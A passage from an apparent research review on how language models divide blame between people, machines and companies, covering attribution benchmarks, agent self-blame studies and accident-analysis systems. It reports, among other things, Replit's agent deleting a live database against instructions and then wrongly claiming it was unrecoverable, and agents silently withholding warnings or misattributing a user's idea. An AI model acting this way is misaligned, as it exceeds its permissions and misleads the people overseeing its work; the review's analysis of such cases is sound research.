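Models may use other rules when a story describes people's intentions and duties as well as what they did. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, the benchmark of 32 models, covers some of these cases, including chains of command. In one, a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two abandoned buildings to shell. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning inside one of them. The platoon leader knows and picks that building anyway. A soldier, who also knows, carries out the order. The model rates each person's responsibility and blame as high, medium, low or none.

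The general is like someone who delegates a choice to an automated system without knowing all the facts, though everyone in this story is human. The standard of comparison is also narrow, because the human answers came from two psychology experts and the researchers kept only the questions on which both agreed.

The study also examined what drives the judgments inside five small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers looked for internal signals of five considerations:

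- whether the person acted deliberately
- whether they acted freely
- whether they knew, or should have known, what would happen
- whether they could have prevented it
- whether they had a duty to prevent it

They then strengthened or weakened each signal just before the model gave its rating, expecting blame to rise or fall with the signal. To rule out accidental effects, they compared the results with those of random changes of the same size.

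The signals for deliberate action and for duty changed ratings as predicted in all five models. The signal for being able to prevent the harm did so least often. If larger models behave the same way in cases involving machines, they may tend to blame supervisors, who keep a duty to prevent harm even when they have little ability to do so. A moral crumple zone could then arise without any bias in favor of machines.

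But a failed attempt to change a model's rating is weak evidence that control doesn't affect the rating. The researchers may have found a poor signal for control, and much larger models could combine these considerations differently.

### Patients who share responsibility for their illness

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* tested 12 much newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and ran seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. In its stories, two patients need the same kidney. Patient B has harmed their own health, for example by smoking, and Patient A has not. The stories involve patients rather than clinicians using AI, but the models still have to judge one person's part in a harm that has several causes.

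The models judged Patient B's responsibility much as people did. On a five-point scale, the models rated the patient's responsibility for the unhealthy behavior at 4.43 on average, and people rated it at 4.42. Ratings of responsibility for not getting the transplant averaged 3.55 among models that reasoned at length, 3.56 among people, and 3.23 among the other models.

Different wording produced a much larger gap between models and people. In a second set of stories, the models rated whether it was Patient B's "own fault" that they did not get the kidney. The models' ratings averaged 2.90 on a seven-point scale, while people's averaged 4.84. Models with and without extended reasoning both gave much lower ratings than people.

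The models were also reluctant to act on their judgments. About 68 percent of people gave the kidney to Patient A, while the models decided at random in 83 percent of trials. The models also rated basing the decision on Patient B's behavior as more unfair than people did. When each question came in a separate session, the share of random decisions fell to 64 percent, so some of this reluctance depended on what the model had already read and answered.

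A model might agree that a driver was responsible for a crash but be reluctant to say that the driver should pay for it. A researcher who asked only about compensation could then mistake the model's view about fairness for a low rating of the driver's responsibility.

The study's most relevant finding is that the models rated Patient B much lower on fault and responsibility when Patient B couldn't easily have known the risk. When Patient B knew that the behavior could cause kidney failure, the models' average ratings were 3.82 for fault and 5.07 for responsibility for the kidney failure. When Patient B didn't know and had no easy way to find out, those averages fell to 1.45 and 2.08. People's averages hardly changed, varying by no more than 0.61 points on either question.

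This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models judge only by what someone did, since Patient B did the same thing in both versions. The models may base their judgments on force in the box-lifting task because it contains little besides numbers, or the newer models may behave differently. An operator who sees a misleading reading in the control room, as at Three Mile Island, somewhat resembles a patient who had no way of knowing the risk. On this evidence, a recent model might excuse such an operator more readily than people would.

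### Bad advice from an AI

In three further versions of the kidney story, an unnamed third party, another person or an AI agent wrongly told both patients that the behavior carried no risk of kidney failure. The AI version appears to be the closest anyone has come to testing models on a joint failure, because the AI's error and the patient's conduct both contributed to the illness.

The models excused a misled patient almost as much as one who had no access to the facts. Whether an AI or a person had misled the patient made little difference, with averages 0.1 to 0.3 points apart on the seven-point scale. This gives no sign of a crumple zone, in which a patient misled by an AI would keep more of the responsibility than one misled by a person.

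However, the models rated only the patient, so their ratings don't show how much they blamed the AI or its developer, if at all. The study also reports no human answers for these versions, so it isn't clear whether people would treat the two sources alike. Doctors, unlike patients, have a professional duty to check the advice they get, so a model could excuse a patient who follows a wrong recommendation and still blame a doctor who accepts one.

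### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have asked a language model to rate both a person and an AI system in a case where both made a mistake. A study using Awad and colleagues' "missed intervention" crash would fill this gap and could test predictions from the rules in the box-lifting studies.

Neither driver does anything to prevent the crash, so both exert zero force. A model using only the force rule would therefore blame the person and the machine equally, but people blamed the person more. If a model also blamed the person more, it could not be using the force rule alone.

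The rules also differ in how blame changes with warning time. Suppose preventing the crash takes 5 units of force, a driver with ten seconds' warning has strength 10, and a driver with half a second has strength 1. If neither driver acts, the force and effort rules give each of them 10 points of blame. The counterfactual rule based on the driver's own ability gives 5.1 points to the driver with ten seconds' warning and none to the other, who couldn't have prevented the crash.

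A medical version could describe a doctor who follows a program's wrong advice and misses a tumor, and vary whether the doctor had any way to spot the error. The model would divide the fault among the doctor, the program, its developer and the hospital, and then do so again with the program ruled out, as the mock jurors did in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*

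## How models assign fault when they took part in the failure

In most experiments so far, models judged events they had no part in. But many failures now involve AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running code, searching databases or sending messages. When a task goes wrong, the user may ask the agent what happened, or a company may have a second model review the work. The agent could excuse itself, as people often do, or accept blame that belongs to the user or the developer.

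### The same failure from two roles

People tend to explain their own failures by circumstances and other people's by character or ability. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models show this actor-observer asymmetry too. They had GPT-5.1 write 200 records of failed tasks whose cause was open to dispute. In one, an agent asked to "clean up" some code deletes the functions that look unused. The request was vague, but the agent could have asked what it meant. The agent works for a human user in half of the records and with another agent in the other half.

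Each model judged every record twice, once with a prompt saying it was the agent that had done the work and once with a prompt saying it was an outside reviewer. Each time, it had to choose between an internal cause, meaning a fault in the agent, and an external one, such as an unclear request.

Li and colleagues count how often a model blamed circumstances when playing the agent but blamed the agent when playing the reviewer. This count can overstate the bias, because a model that answered at random would show this pattern in 25 cases out of 100 and the reverse in another 25. The table, calculated from the paper's results, shows how often each model, in each role, blamed the agent. The difference between the two rates is the net bias.

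| Model | User and agent: as agent | User and agent: as reviewer | Two agents: as agent | Two agents: as reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95 | 99 | 45 | 65 |
| GPT-5 | 73 | 94 | 43 | 56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 80 | 96 | 37 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85 | 96 | 39 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55 | 80 | 35 | 61 |
| QwQ-32B | 77 | 92 | 32 | 53 |

Every model blamed the agent more often as a reviewer than as a participant, by 13 to 26 cases out of 100 when two agents worked together. When the agent worked for a human user, GPT-5.1 blamed it almost every time in both roles, so the gap was only 4 cases. Li and colleagues take this small gap as a sign that more capable models are less biased, but with two agents GPT-5.1's gap was 20, about the same as the other models'.

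The prompts also changed the model's job, not just who had done the work. A model acting as a reviewer might blame the agent more because reviewers are supposed to find faults, rather than because it is judging someone else. A third prompt, for a bystander with no reviewing duties, would help separate these explanations.

In the first two columns, all six models usually blamed the agent rather than the user's request, even when they were playing the agent. This is the opposite of a moral crumple zone, but the cases favored blaming the agent. The instructions for writing them specified a user who leaves out something "obvious to a human" and an agent that confidently carries on. The user also wasn't supervising the agent and had no duty to catch its mistakes, unlike a safety driver or a nurse.

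The records with two agents described different events, so the table can't show whether models blamed the other party less because it was human. A researcher could test this by using the same record twice, changing only whether a person or another agent made the vague request.

### Training a model to ignore its role

Li and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to give the same verdict in either role. They needed failures with a known cause, so they used a system that retrieves evidence and then uses it to answer a question about a financial report or write a database query. If the retrieved evidence was incomplete, the agent that wrote the answer could not have succeeded, so the cause was external. If the evidence was complete and the answer was wrong, the cause was internal.

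The method, called ReTAS, makes the model reason in three steps. It begins with the verdict its role suggests, then checks the evidence against that verdict, and finally settles on a cause and a remedy. GPT-5.1 wrote examples that started from a defensive agent or a harsh reviewer and reached the same conclusion. After learning from these, the model practiced on its own and received a reward R for each attempt:

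R = R₁ + 2R₂ + 4R₃

R₁ rewards the three-step format, R₂ the correct cause and R₃ the correct answer to the original question.

On the financial questions, the untrained model found the correct cause in 50.0 percent of cases and showed the actor-observer pattern in 22.7 percent. Prompting it to follow the three steps, without training, raised accuracy to 57.6 percent and reduced the pattern to 14.1 percent. Training raised accuracy to 71.2 percent and reduced the pattern to 5.4 percent. On the database queries, training reduced the pattern from 22.2 to 10.2 percent, but the trained model still changed its verdict when its role changed in 21.9 percent of cases. The improvement is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use, because the comparison prompts explicitly cast the model as a defensive agent or a critical observer.

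Li and colleagues gave the 200 disputed records to the model they had trained on financial questions, and it blamed the user more often, and the agent less often, than the other models did. They describe this as distributing responsibility according to the evidence. But GPT-5.1 had written those records to have no correct answer, so blaming the user more often is not clearly an improvement. Training can make a model's verdicts consistent without making them fair to the people involved, and in this model's training data an external cause always meant missing evidence, never a person's mistake.

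### Credit and blame between partners

In Li and colleagues' experiment, the models only pretended to have done the work, but *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* asked agents about choices they had made. It compared 764 people with 800 agents built on Llama-3.3-70B in a two-player game that paired people with people and agents with agents.

In each round, both partners privately chose one of nine locations. Locations closer to a predator were worth more points but carried a higher risk of attack. The pair went to the midpoint of their choices, rounded up, so choices of 3 and 6 took them to location 5. Both then won points, or lost points if the predator attacked. Each partner saw the other's choice and rated how much credit they deserved for a win, or how much blame for a loss, on a five-level scale from "completely my partner" to "completely me".

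The table shows the average share that players assigned themselves, in percent.

| Player's choice | People: credit | People: blame | Agents: credit | Agents: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer than partner's | 47 | 30 | 43 | 43 |
| Same as partner's | 52 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Riskier than partner's | 66 | 62 | 66 | 57 |

People who had chosen more cautiously than their partner took nearly half the credit for wins but less than a third of the blame for losses. Cautious agents took about as much of the credit as of the blame. Among agents, the riskier partner instead claimed more credit than blame.

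When two partners chose differently, one played safer and the other riskier. If they agreed about responsibility, the shares they claimed would add up to about 100 percent. People's shares of blame added up to 92 percent and their shares of credit to 113, so they left some blame unclaimed and claimed too much credit. The agents' shares of blame added up to almost exactly 100 percent and their shares of credit to 109, so on average they claimed too much credit but didn't avoid blame.

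The agents did not necessarily judge each round carefully, since they chose an equal split, the midpoint of the scale, in 74 percent of rounds and never took all the responsibility. The blame people accepted also depended more on what they had done. After a loss, people accepted 6.6 more points of blame for each step their choice was closer to the predator than their partner's, while agents accepted 3.6 more. Bigelow and colleagues similarly found that models' judgments are less like people's after failures than after successes.

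An equal split is hard to defend when one partner has been much more reckless, and it is a poor guide to which partner the agent would blame if it had to name one culprit. The agents answered without first writing out their reasoning, and the prompts gave each an attitude to risk, telling half to lean toward the bolder option. Other models or instructions might therefore produce more varied answers.

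The study did not pair people with agents. If both assigned blame as they did in the table, a cautious person would accept 30 percent of the blame for a loss and a riskier agent 57 percent, leaving 13 percent unclaimed. If the person had taken the greater risk, their shares would total 105 percent. But people might answer differently if they knew their partner was a machine, as they did in the lending experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues.

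### A self-excusing bias that wasn't there

Something other than self-protection may explain why an agent rarely blames its own side. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a six-step supply chain, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods at a shop. A separate agent handled each step and filed a report in which it could flag a problem and name the step where it began. Arslan introduced a fault at one of the first five steps and divided the chain among one, three or six companies.

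The agents seemed to protect their own company. When three companies shared the chain, agents using GPT-4.1 mini identified the faulty step 13.4 percent of the time if it belonged to their own company and 44.3 percent of the time if it belonged to another. With six companies, the figures were 6.1 and 37.2 percent. Agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same pattern, with gaps of 17 and 45 percentage points.

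This comparison is flawed because an agent's own company is also close to it in the chain. With six companies, each handles one step, so a fault at the agent's own company must have begun at the agent's own step. The agent finds the defect in its incoming material, so it attributes the defect to an earlier step. Faults at other companies began further back. A difference between nearby and distant faults will therefore look like a difference between the agent's company and others.

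The apparent bias disappeared when Arslan controlled for distance, the number of steps between the fault and the agent reporting it. The decisive check used chains in which one company owned every step, so no agent had another company to blame. Among agents one step after the fault, accuracy still ranged from 5.4 to 97.7 percent, depending only on where in the chain the fault began.

Finally, Arslan compared the same positions in chains with one company and with three. Dividing the chain among companies made almost no difference to accuracy, which was 97.7 percent with one company and 97.6 percent with three at one position, 5.4 and 1.6 percent at another, and 16.4 and 17.3 percent at a third.

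Agents can be less accurate about their own company than about others even if they ignore which company owns which step. GPT-4.1 mini named step 1 in 95 percent of cases where a document was missing, so suppose that the agents in a chain of six companies always blame step 1. Faults are equally common at steps 1 to 5, and every agent from the faulty step onward files a report. An agent judging a fault at its own step is right only if that is step 1, which is one time in five, or 20 percent. With one fault at each of the five steps, agents at later steps file 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 reports, of which only the five about step 1 are right, or 33 percent.

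A study of a doctor working with a diagnostic agent could have the same problem. The agent might blame the doctor more often simply because it can see the doctor's final decision but not the flaws in its own training. A fair test would compare cases where the agent had equally good evidence of both parties' mistakes.

### When the agent adopts the user's mistake

A user can also contribute to a failure by giving bad advice. In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) added misleading suggestions to tasks from six existing tests of AI models. In the programming tasks, for example, the user confidently recommended changing the wrong part of the code. The tasks and their correct solutions stayed the same, so the agent could still succeed by ignoring the advice. All five models generally did worse with the bad advice. The largest relative drop was 46.7 percent, for Gemini 3.1 Pro on command-line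 tasks.

The agents sometimes wrote about the user's idea as if it were their own. In one task, the user wanted to change a function called "stack", and the agent wrote in its reasoning that its "gut feeling" was that the problem lay there. Wu and colleagues had a language model search the reasoning of two Gemini models for statements in which the agent claimed an idea as its own or credited it to the user. A second check identified which of these statements were about the misleading suggestion.

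They applied the same procedure to runs in which the user had made no suggestion. Some statements still matched, because an agent can come up with the same wrong idea by itself and the checking model can make mistakes. For both models, agents presented the idea as their own more than twice as often when the user had suggested it.

Wu and colleagues call this source confusion, but it may be partly a habit of style. Someone who accepts a colleague's theory might also write "I think the problem is here" without forgetting who suggested it. A researcher could distinguish confusion from style by asking the agent afterward where the idea came from.

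Either way, the agent's notes become a misleading record of the failure. A reviewer who reads only those notes would see no sign of the user's part and would blame the agent for having a bad idea and acting on it. Wu and colleagues also describe agents that notice the failure and blame their own code or tool use rather than the advice. A reviewer who also has the user's original message could correct the record.

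A reviewer who reads only the conversation can also mistake an agent's silence for a failure to notice a problem. In simulated customer-service tasks, the agents recognized in their private reasoning that the user's suggestion was wrong or against the rules in an average of 92 percent of cases. Yet the three Gemini models didn't tell the user in 23 to 34 percent of the cases where they had recognized it. The private reasoning would show that the agent had noticed the problem and said nothing, which most people would consider more blameworthy than not noticing. The user also never received a warning, which is a reason to blame the user less.

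This silence resembles sycophancy, models' tendency to go along with what a user says. A model that avoids contradicting the user during a task may also avoid blaming the user afterward, but Wu and colleagues didn't ask the agents who was at fault.

### What an agent's apology is worth

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported on X that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database after he had told it to make no more changes. When he questioned the agent, it wrote that it had acted without permission and had panicked. It also wrote that he couldn't restore the data, but he then did.

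An apology like this is an unreliable judgment of fault, because the agent had just been wrong about a simple factual question, whether the data could be recovered. Its explanation is no more reliable. "Panicked" describes a human state that might lead someone to delete a database, but the agent could have written it because such words are common in human apologies.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded that deleting the production data should never have been possible and that the company was starting to separate development and production databases automatically. This suggests that the product's design contributed to the failure. An agent that takes all the blame can draw attention away from design decisions. The agent's apology could therefore protect the company that built it, much as blaming the operator protects the technology in a moral crumple zone.

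An apology is also weak evidence if the agent would have apologized anyway. GPT-5.1, playing the agent, found itself at fault in 95 of Li and colleagues' 100 disputed cases with a human user. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent apologizes in 95 percent of the failures that are mainly its fault and 90 percent of those that are mainly someone else's. If both kinds are equally common, the chance that the agent is mainly at fault after it apologizes is:

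0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 0.51

The apology raised the probability by only one percentage point. The agent's view before the damage could be quite different, since *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models tend to rate actions more leniently when they appear as the models' own earlier output.

An unreliable account can still influence later verdicts. Arslan had separate models, acting as auditors, read the supply-chain agents' reports and decide where each fault had begun. In 95 percent of cases, the main auditor chose a step that one of the agents had suggested. When none of the agents using GPT-4.1 mini had suggested the correct step, this auditor found it only 4.1 percent of the time, compared with 60.3 percent when it worked from the original documents for the same cases.

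Much of the error came from the phrase in the reports that named the suspected step. When Arslan deleted only that phrase, the auditor's accuracy in these cases rose from 4.1 to 45.2 percent. Newer auditors also improved, with GPT-5 going from 5.0 to 28.1 percent and Claude Sonnet 5 from 13.5 to 52.5 percent. But when an agent had suggested the right step, deleting the phrase reduced the main auditor's accuracy from 70.5 to 55.7 percent. In a second simulation, about software development, Arslan found no clear drop of this kind.

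These auditors were tracing the cause of a fault, not assigning blame for it, but a model that reads an agent's apology before judging an incident could be influenced in the same way. An investigator could first give the model the commands, permissions and user instructions without the apology, then add the apology and check whether the verdict changes. For the Replit incident, the question should also name the company and the user.

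## Models used to analyse accident reports and assign traffic liability

Engineers have begun using language models to find the causes of real accidents or decide who was at fault. These systems work from incident reports, pilots' accounts and dashcam video instead of vignettes. Most of them give the model a fixed list of answers, and that list often determines whether the model can blame an operator, a machine or a company.

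### Incident reports from automated vehicles

*CRASH* (Silva, Yasmin and Shoker, 2026) used a version of DeepSeek-R1 to analyse 2,168 crash reports that companies filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration between 2021 and 2025. For each report, the model assessed whether the automated vehicle had contributed to the crash and whether its system had reacted late. It also chose a primary cause and could add a secondary one. If the primary cause was the system, the model named the part that failed.

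| Primary cause | Share of reports | What the code covers |
|---|---|---|
| System | 69% | Perception, planning, control, handover to the driver, software, hardware |
| Human | 27.3% | The vehicle's operator and other road users |
| Environment | 2.8% | Weather, road conditions, complex traffic |

Perception failures account for 1,245 of the 1,497 system cases, planning for 149, control for 49 and handover for 32.

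When the model names a person as the cause, it uses the same code for an inattentive safety operator and for another driver who rear-ends the car. Silva and colleagues don't report how often the code applied to each, so the 27.3 percent is not the rate at which the model blamed operators. Much of that share is probably blame on other drivers, because about half of the incidents were rear-end collisions and the prompt's example of a human cause is a driver who hits an automated vehicle waiting at a red light.

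The prompt also contains rules for assigning responsibility. If the vehicle was moving and its actions contributed to the crash, or if it reacted late, the model must record that it failed. If the vehicle was stationary and another car hit it from behind, the model must record a failure only if the vehicle could have avoided the collision. Silva and colleagues wrote these rules partly to stop the model from using its own default judgments about liability. The 69 percent figure therefore reflects the rules as well as the reports, and is poor evidence of whom the model would blame without the rules.

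They classify a delayed handover as a system failure, but under the aviation standards Elish describes, the pilot can be the only party officially at fault when a handover goes wrong.

The researchers excluded many of the crashes most relevant to joint failures from the model's input because the reports had redacted or missing narratives. They began with 7,892 reports and kept 1,764 of the 1,790 about automated driving systems, but only 352 of the 2,582 about driver-assistance systems, which rely on a human driver to supervise them.

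Five researchers from the same group checked the model's answers in 50 cases, with two reviewers per case. An answer counted as correct if either reviewer accepted it. By this lenient standard, the model was right 86 percent of the time about whether the vehicle had contributed, 76 percent about the primary cause and 46 percent about which part had failed. If two reviewers had each accepted half of the answers at random, 75 percent would have counted as correct. The reviewers agreed with each other only 53 to 67 percent of the time.

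The model may also name the system too often. It answered "system" in 69 percent of the full set, while the reviewers settled on that answer in 42 percent of the 50 sampled cases. This is only a reason for caution, because the sample may have contained a smaller share of system failures than the full set, and the other 58 percent may include cases where the reviewers couldn't settle on an answer.

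### A classification system for human error

Aviation investigators have long used a standard list of human errors, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). *Human Error and General Aviation Accidents*, a US government report that uses it, describes accidents as chains of events that often end with "the unsafe acts of aircrew". Version 8.0, from the US Department of Defense, has four layers:

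- unsafe acts, such as errors of skill or judgment and knowing departures from the rules
- preconditions for those acts, such as fatigue, bad weather, poor planning or the technology in the cockpit
- supervision
- organizational influences, such as policies, resources and training programs

An investigator can use the upper layers to trace a pilot's mistake back to a manager or a policy, but none of the main categories covers the aircraft's manufacturer.

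*Accident investigation via LLMs reasoning* (2025) turned HFACS into a series of questions for GPT-4o, which read witnesses' accounts of accidents in general aviation, mostly involving small private aircraft. *LLM-Driven Life-Cycle Accident Investigation in General Aviation* (Liu, 2025) explains the method in more detail. The model first decides whether the accident was due to the pilot's skill-based errors, errors of judgment or known deviations from the rules. It then looks for the preconditions that led to those acts. The questions leave out supervision and organizations because private flights rarely involve either.

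In Liu's worked example, a pilot with an injured foot in a medical boot couldn't brake fully, so he asked his passenger to brake during the landing. The plane ran off the runway into a ditch. The analysis lists two unsafe acts by the pilot, poor control of the aircraft and a rushed or delayed action. It adds four preconditions: injury, physical overexertion, poor communication and inadequate planning. Blaming this pilot is reasonable, but nothing in the quoted account suggests that he overexerted himself. Giving a model a long list of possible human failings may lead it to report more of them than the evidence supports.

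The bigger difficulty comes when a machine fails. Suppose a faulty sensor makes the autopilot push the plane's nose down, and the pilot can't recover in time. The model can answer that the pilot made no error, but it has no way to name the autopilot as the cause of the crash. It can list the autopilot only under "technological environment", as a precondition for something the pilot did wrong.

Liu designed the method to find human errors, which can give investigators useful early leads. *Accident investigation via LLMs reasoning* reports that it found them better than four simpler prompts did, and that GPT-4o outperformed human experts on certain kinds of error. These results show how well a model can tell one human error from another, but not how often pilots rather than machines cause accidents, because the method covers only pilots' errors.

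Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025), in *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, built the same restriction into a model's training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to assign ten codes from the first two HFACS layers, using accident records that experts had already labeled. The model lost 0.25 points for each code it produced that wasn't on the list, so it would have paid a penalty for inventing a code for autopilot failure. It earned 2 points for exactly matching the reference answer, and partial credit according to this formula:

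partial credit = 0.1 + 0.9 × (correct codes named / codes in the reference answer)

The formula gives no points if no code is correct, and it deducts none for extra codes. If the reference answer is a single code, a model that lists all ten still earns the full 1 point of partial credit, though it misses the 2-point bonus. Training raised exact matches from 4 to 18 percent, while partial-match accuracy reached 88 percent. The gap between 18 and 88 percent could mean that the model often names too many errors, although leaving out codes would also reduce exact matches.

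Three of the ten codes were so rare in the real records that Ahmadi and colleagues had GPT-5 write artificial accident reports to provide more examples. One of the three codes was technological environment, the only one that covers the machine's role.

### ChatGPT's caution about human factors

An older study appears to show a model blaming people less often than human analysts do. In *Examining the Potential of Generative Language Models for Aviation Safety Analysis*, Tikayat Ray, Bhat and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 to analyse 9,984 reports from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US database of incidents that pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report themselves. The model chose from twelve human-factors issues, such as fatigue, distraction and confusion. When it named an issue, safety analysts had assigned the same one 61 percent of the time. The model named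 every issue except inadequate training or qualifications less often than the analysts did, which the researchers called cautious.

But they had selected only reports in which analysts had already labeled human factors as the primary problem. The model's caution therefore applied only to which human failings it named, and the study couldn't test whether it would have preferred to blame a machine. It rarely chose "human–machine interface", the issue closest to a badly designed cockpit. In one incident where someone had installed the wrong navigation database, the analyst named the human–machine interface and the pilot's situational awareness, while the model named training.

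Tikayat Ray and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 who was responsible, offering general options such as the flight crew, dispatchers and air traffic control. The model named the flight crew in 5,877 reports, air traffic control in 1,971, ground personnel in 805 and maintenance in 738. It sometimes gave answers outside these options, such as a particular control tower. The researchers checked only about 1 percent of the reports by hand, though the large number for flight crews may be accurate for this sample. They studied human-factors incidents and left technical failures for future work, so their results can't show how the model would divide blame between a crew and a faulty autopilot.

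### Dividing fault in road accidents

Other systems decide who was at fault as well as what caused the accident. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *AITP*, trained a model to watch a traffic video and decide whether one party bears the main responsibility, two parties share it equally, or no accident occurred. Three trained annotators labeled each of 6,254 videos, 2,000 of which came from a dataset of ordinary driving, and consulted certified traffic safety specialists to settle disagreements. A party with more than 70 percent of the fault bore the main responsibility, while roughly 50 to 60 percent each counted as an equal share, so a 65 to 35 split fits neither category. The paper cites the driving experiments by Awad and colleagues beside these thresholds, but those experiments measured public opinion about invented crashes, not official standards of fault.

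The trained model chose the correct answer for 72.2 percent of accident videos, compared with 19.0 percent for the model it was built on, which usually failed to detect the accident. Giving the trained model relevant traffic laws raised its accuracy only to 72.7 percent.

A second system, TrafficRAG, writes a full liability report. *Traffic Accident Liability Determination* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,584 cases, for which a language model drafted accident descriptions. Annotators corrected the descriptions and completed reference reports that divided the liability. Given a new video, TrafficRAG describes the accident, retrieves Chinese traffic laws and similar past cases, and passes them to another model, Qwen3-Max, which writes the report.

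The liability shares TrafficRAG assigned differed from the reference shares by 5.48 percentage points on average. Without laws or past cases, the average error was 31.81 points. Laws alone reduced it to 23.58, and past cases alone to 15.69. Using both reduced it to 10.36, and selecting laws and cases that supported the same conclusion reduced it to 5.48. The system therefore gets much of its division of fault from earlier verdicts. This helps when those verdicts are good, but Li, Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the system may also reproduce the verdicts' biases.

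The labels in the third system came from a language model. Tamura and Shin (2026), in *Responsibility Distribution Estimation in Ego-View Accident Videos with Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave an unnamed model eight frames from each dashcam video and existing notes on the accident's cause and prevention. The model divided 100 percent of the responsibility between the car with the camera and the other party. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on these answers.

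The trained model gave exactly the same percentage as the labels in 79.1 percent of test cases, while GPT-5, without this training, did so in 38.5 percent. This shows that the smaller model learned to imitate the labeling model, not that it judged accidents better than GPT-5. GPT-5 agreed with the labels about who was mainly responsible in 89.0 percent of cases. Its agreement fell to 62.6 percent when it received only a description of the scene. Tamura and Shin take the drop as proof that the images matter, but this version also appears to have left out the notes on the accident's cause. A better comparison would have removed the images and kept the notes.

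None of the three systems identifies automated vehicles among its cases. The parties in Zhou and Zhang's system include pedestrians, trucks, taxis and the car with the camera, but the system doesn't separate a car from its driver. If a driverless taxi hit someone, the model could find the taxi responsible without distinguishing between its software, its remote operator and the company, so the result wouldn't show whether a person was blamed for the machine's failure.

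### Blame inherited from reports and categories

The Tempe crash shows how much the assignment of blame depends on the categories a scheme allows. The table matches each scheme's categories to the facts the NTSB established. No model produced these matches, and applying HFACS to a safety driver means treating her like a pilot.

| Scheme | Closest available answers | What it can't single out |
|---|---|---|
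| CRASH | System failure in perception, with a late response; human as a secondary cause | Uber's decision not to let its system brake in emergencies |
| HFACS, first two layers | Error or known deviation by Vasquez; the driving system as a precondition | The driving system or Uber as the main cause |
| AITP | Main responsibility on the car or on Herzberg, or an equal split | Vasquez, the driving system or Uber |
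| Dashcam percentages | A division between the car and Herzberg | Vasquez, the driving system or Uber |

A model could apply all four schemes correctly and still appear biased against the machine under the first, against the operator under the second and against neither under the others. Someone who saw only its HFACS answers might conclude that it was biased against operators.

The people who write accident reports also influence how models assign blame. If a company reports that its safety operator "failed to intervene" but omits that the warning came half a second before impact, a model that reads only this report has good reason to blame the operator. The auditors in Arslan's simulated supply chain usually followed the reports they read, although no human worked in that chain.

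Reports don't always favor the people or companies that file them. Companies filed the reports that Silva and colleagues used, yet the model named the system as the main cause in most of them. In general aviation, the accounts come mainly from pilots, who may leave out their own mistakes, which would lead a model to blame them too little.

The categories or the reports could therefore create a moral crumple zone even if the model itself treats people and machines alike. This is an inference, because none of these studies held the accident constant while changing the list of possible culprits or who wrote the report.

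A researcher could test whether the HFACS categories affect how a model assigns blame by using a crash in which a safety operator was distracted and the system warned too late. The model would judge the company's account, the operator's account and a neutral record of the facts, each once with only the first two HFACS layers and once with added codes for an automation failure and a company decision. If the model blamed the operator less with the extra codes, the categories would explain the difference. If it still mainly blamed the operator when given every code and the neutral record, the explanation would more likely lie in the model or in what the operator actually did.

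## How wording, answer format and the asker change the verdict

A model has a stable view of who is to blame if its answer changes with the facts that bear on fault but not with irrelevant details. The categories used in accident analysis can determine who gets the blame before the model reads the report. The wording of the story, the answer format and the person asking can also change the verdict.

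### Preventing a crash and being responsible for it

*Victim Blaming Bias in Traffic Accidents Using Large Language Models* (Oguz, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on 144 short news-style reports of a driver crashing into a tree. Each driver was distracted, speeding or short of sleep, and either died or suffered a spinal cord injury. The reports also varied the driver's age and gender, the city, and whether the driver was on a private trip or delivering food.

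The models answered three questions about each report, always in the same order and in the same chat. The first was how to prevent similar crashes and who should do it, which they had to answer as road safety experts. The second was who was "the most responsible". For the third, they rated responsibility from 1 to 5 for six levels of the road system, ranging from government policy to the people involved and their equipment.

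The models made 2,561 suggestions for prevention, and 89.5 percent were systemic, meaning they gave the job to someone other than the driver. This count is generous because it includes government campaigns telling drivers to put their phones away. Public awareness campaigns by governments and civil society groups made up about an eighth of all suggestions.

When asked who was responsible, the models named the driver in all 144 answers about private trips. For work trips, they named the delivery company in 100 of the 144 answers (69.4 percent). The table, calculated from the thesis's results, breaks down the work-trip answers by what the driver did.

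| Work trip | Driver most responsible | Company most responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Fell asleep after a 16-hour shift | 0 | 48 |
| Speeding | 7 | 41 |
| Distracted | 37 | 11 |

Oguz concludes that the models adapt their analysis to whatever answer the question seems to call for, and calls the shift toward the company "context-driven scapegoating". The results don't require that reading, because someone can consistently hold a driver responsible for looking at a phone and also want the city to build a safer road. The work reports also contained facts about the job. The sleeping driver had been working for 16 hours straight, and the speeding driver was trying to complete a delivery on time. The models reasonably blamed the company most where the job had most to do with the crash.

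DeepSeek-V3's answers about distracted delivery drivers are harder to defend. It named the company in 9 of 12 fatal crashes but only 1 of 12 non-fatal ones, even though the drivers behaved the same way. The model answered only once per report, so a second run might give different results.

None of these crashes involved an automated system, so applying the results to the operators and deployers of such systems is an inference. A model may blame the deployer more readily when the report says that the operator was at work and describes what the job demanded. When the owner of a partly automated car crashes on a private trip, no employer is involved, and a model might name the owner every time, even if the manufacturer contributed as much as the delivery company did. The Tempe crash most resembles the case of the distracted delivery driver, whom GPT-4o held most responsible in 23 of 24 answers.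 A better test would keep the operator's conduct the same and change only whether the trip was private or paid, then add the company's failings separately.

### Retelling the same dispute

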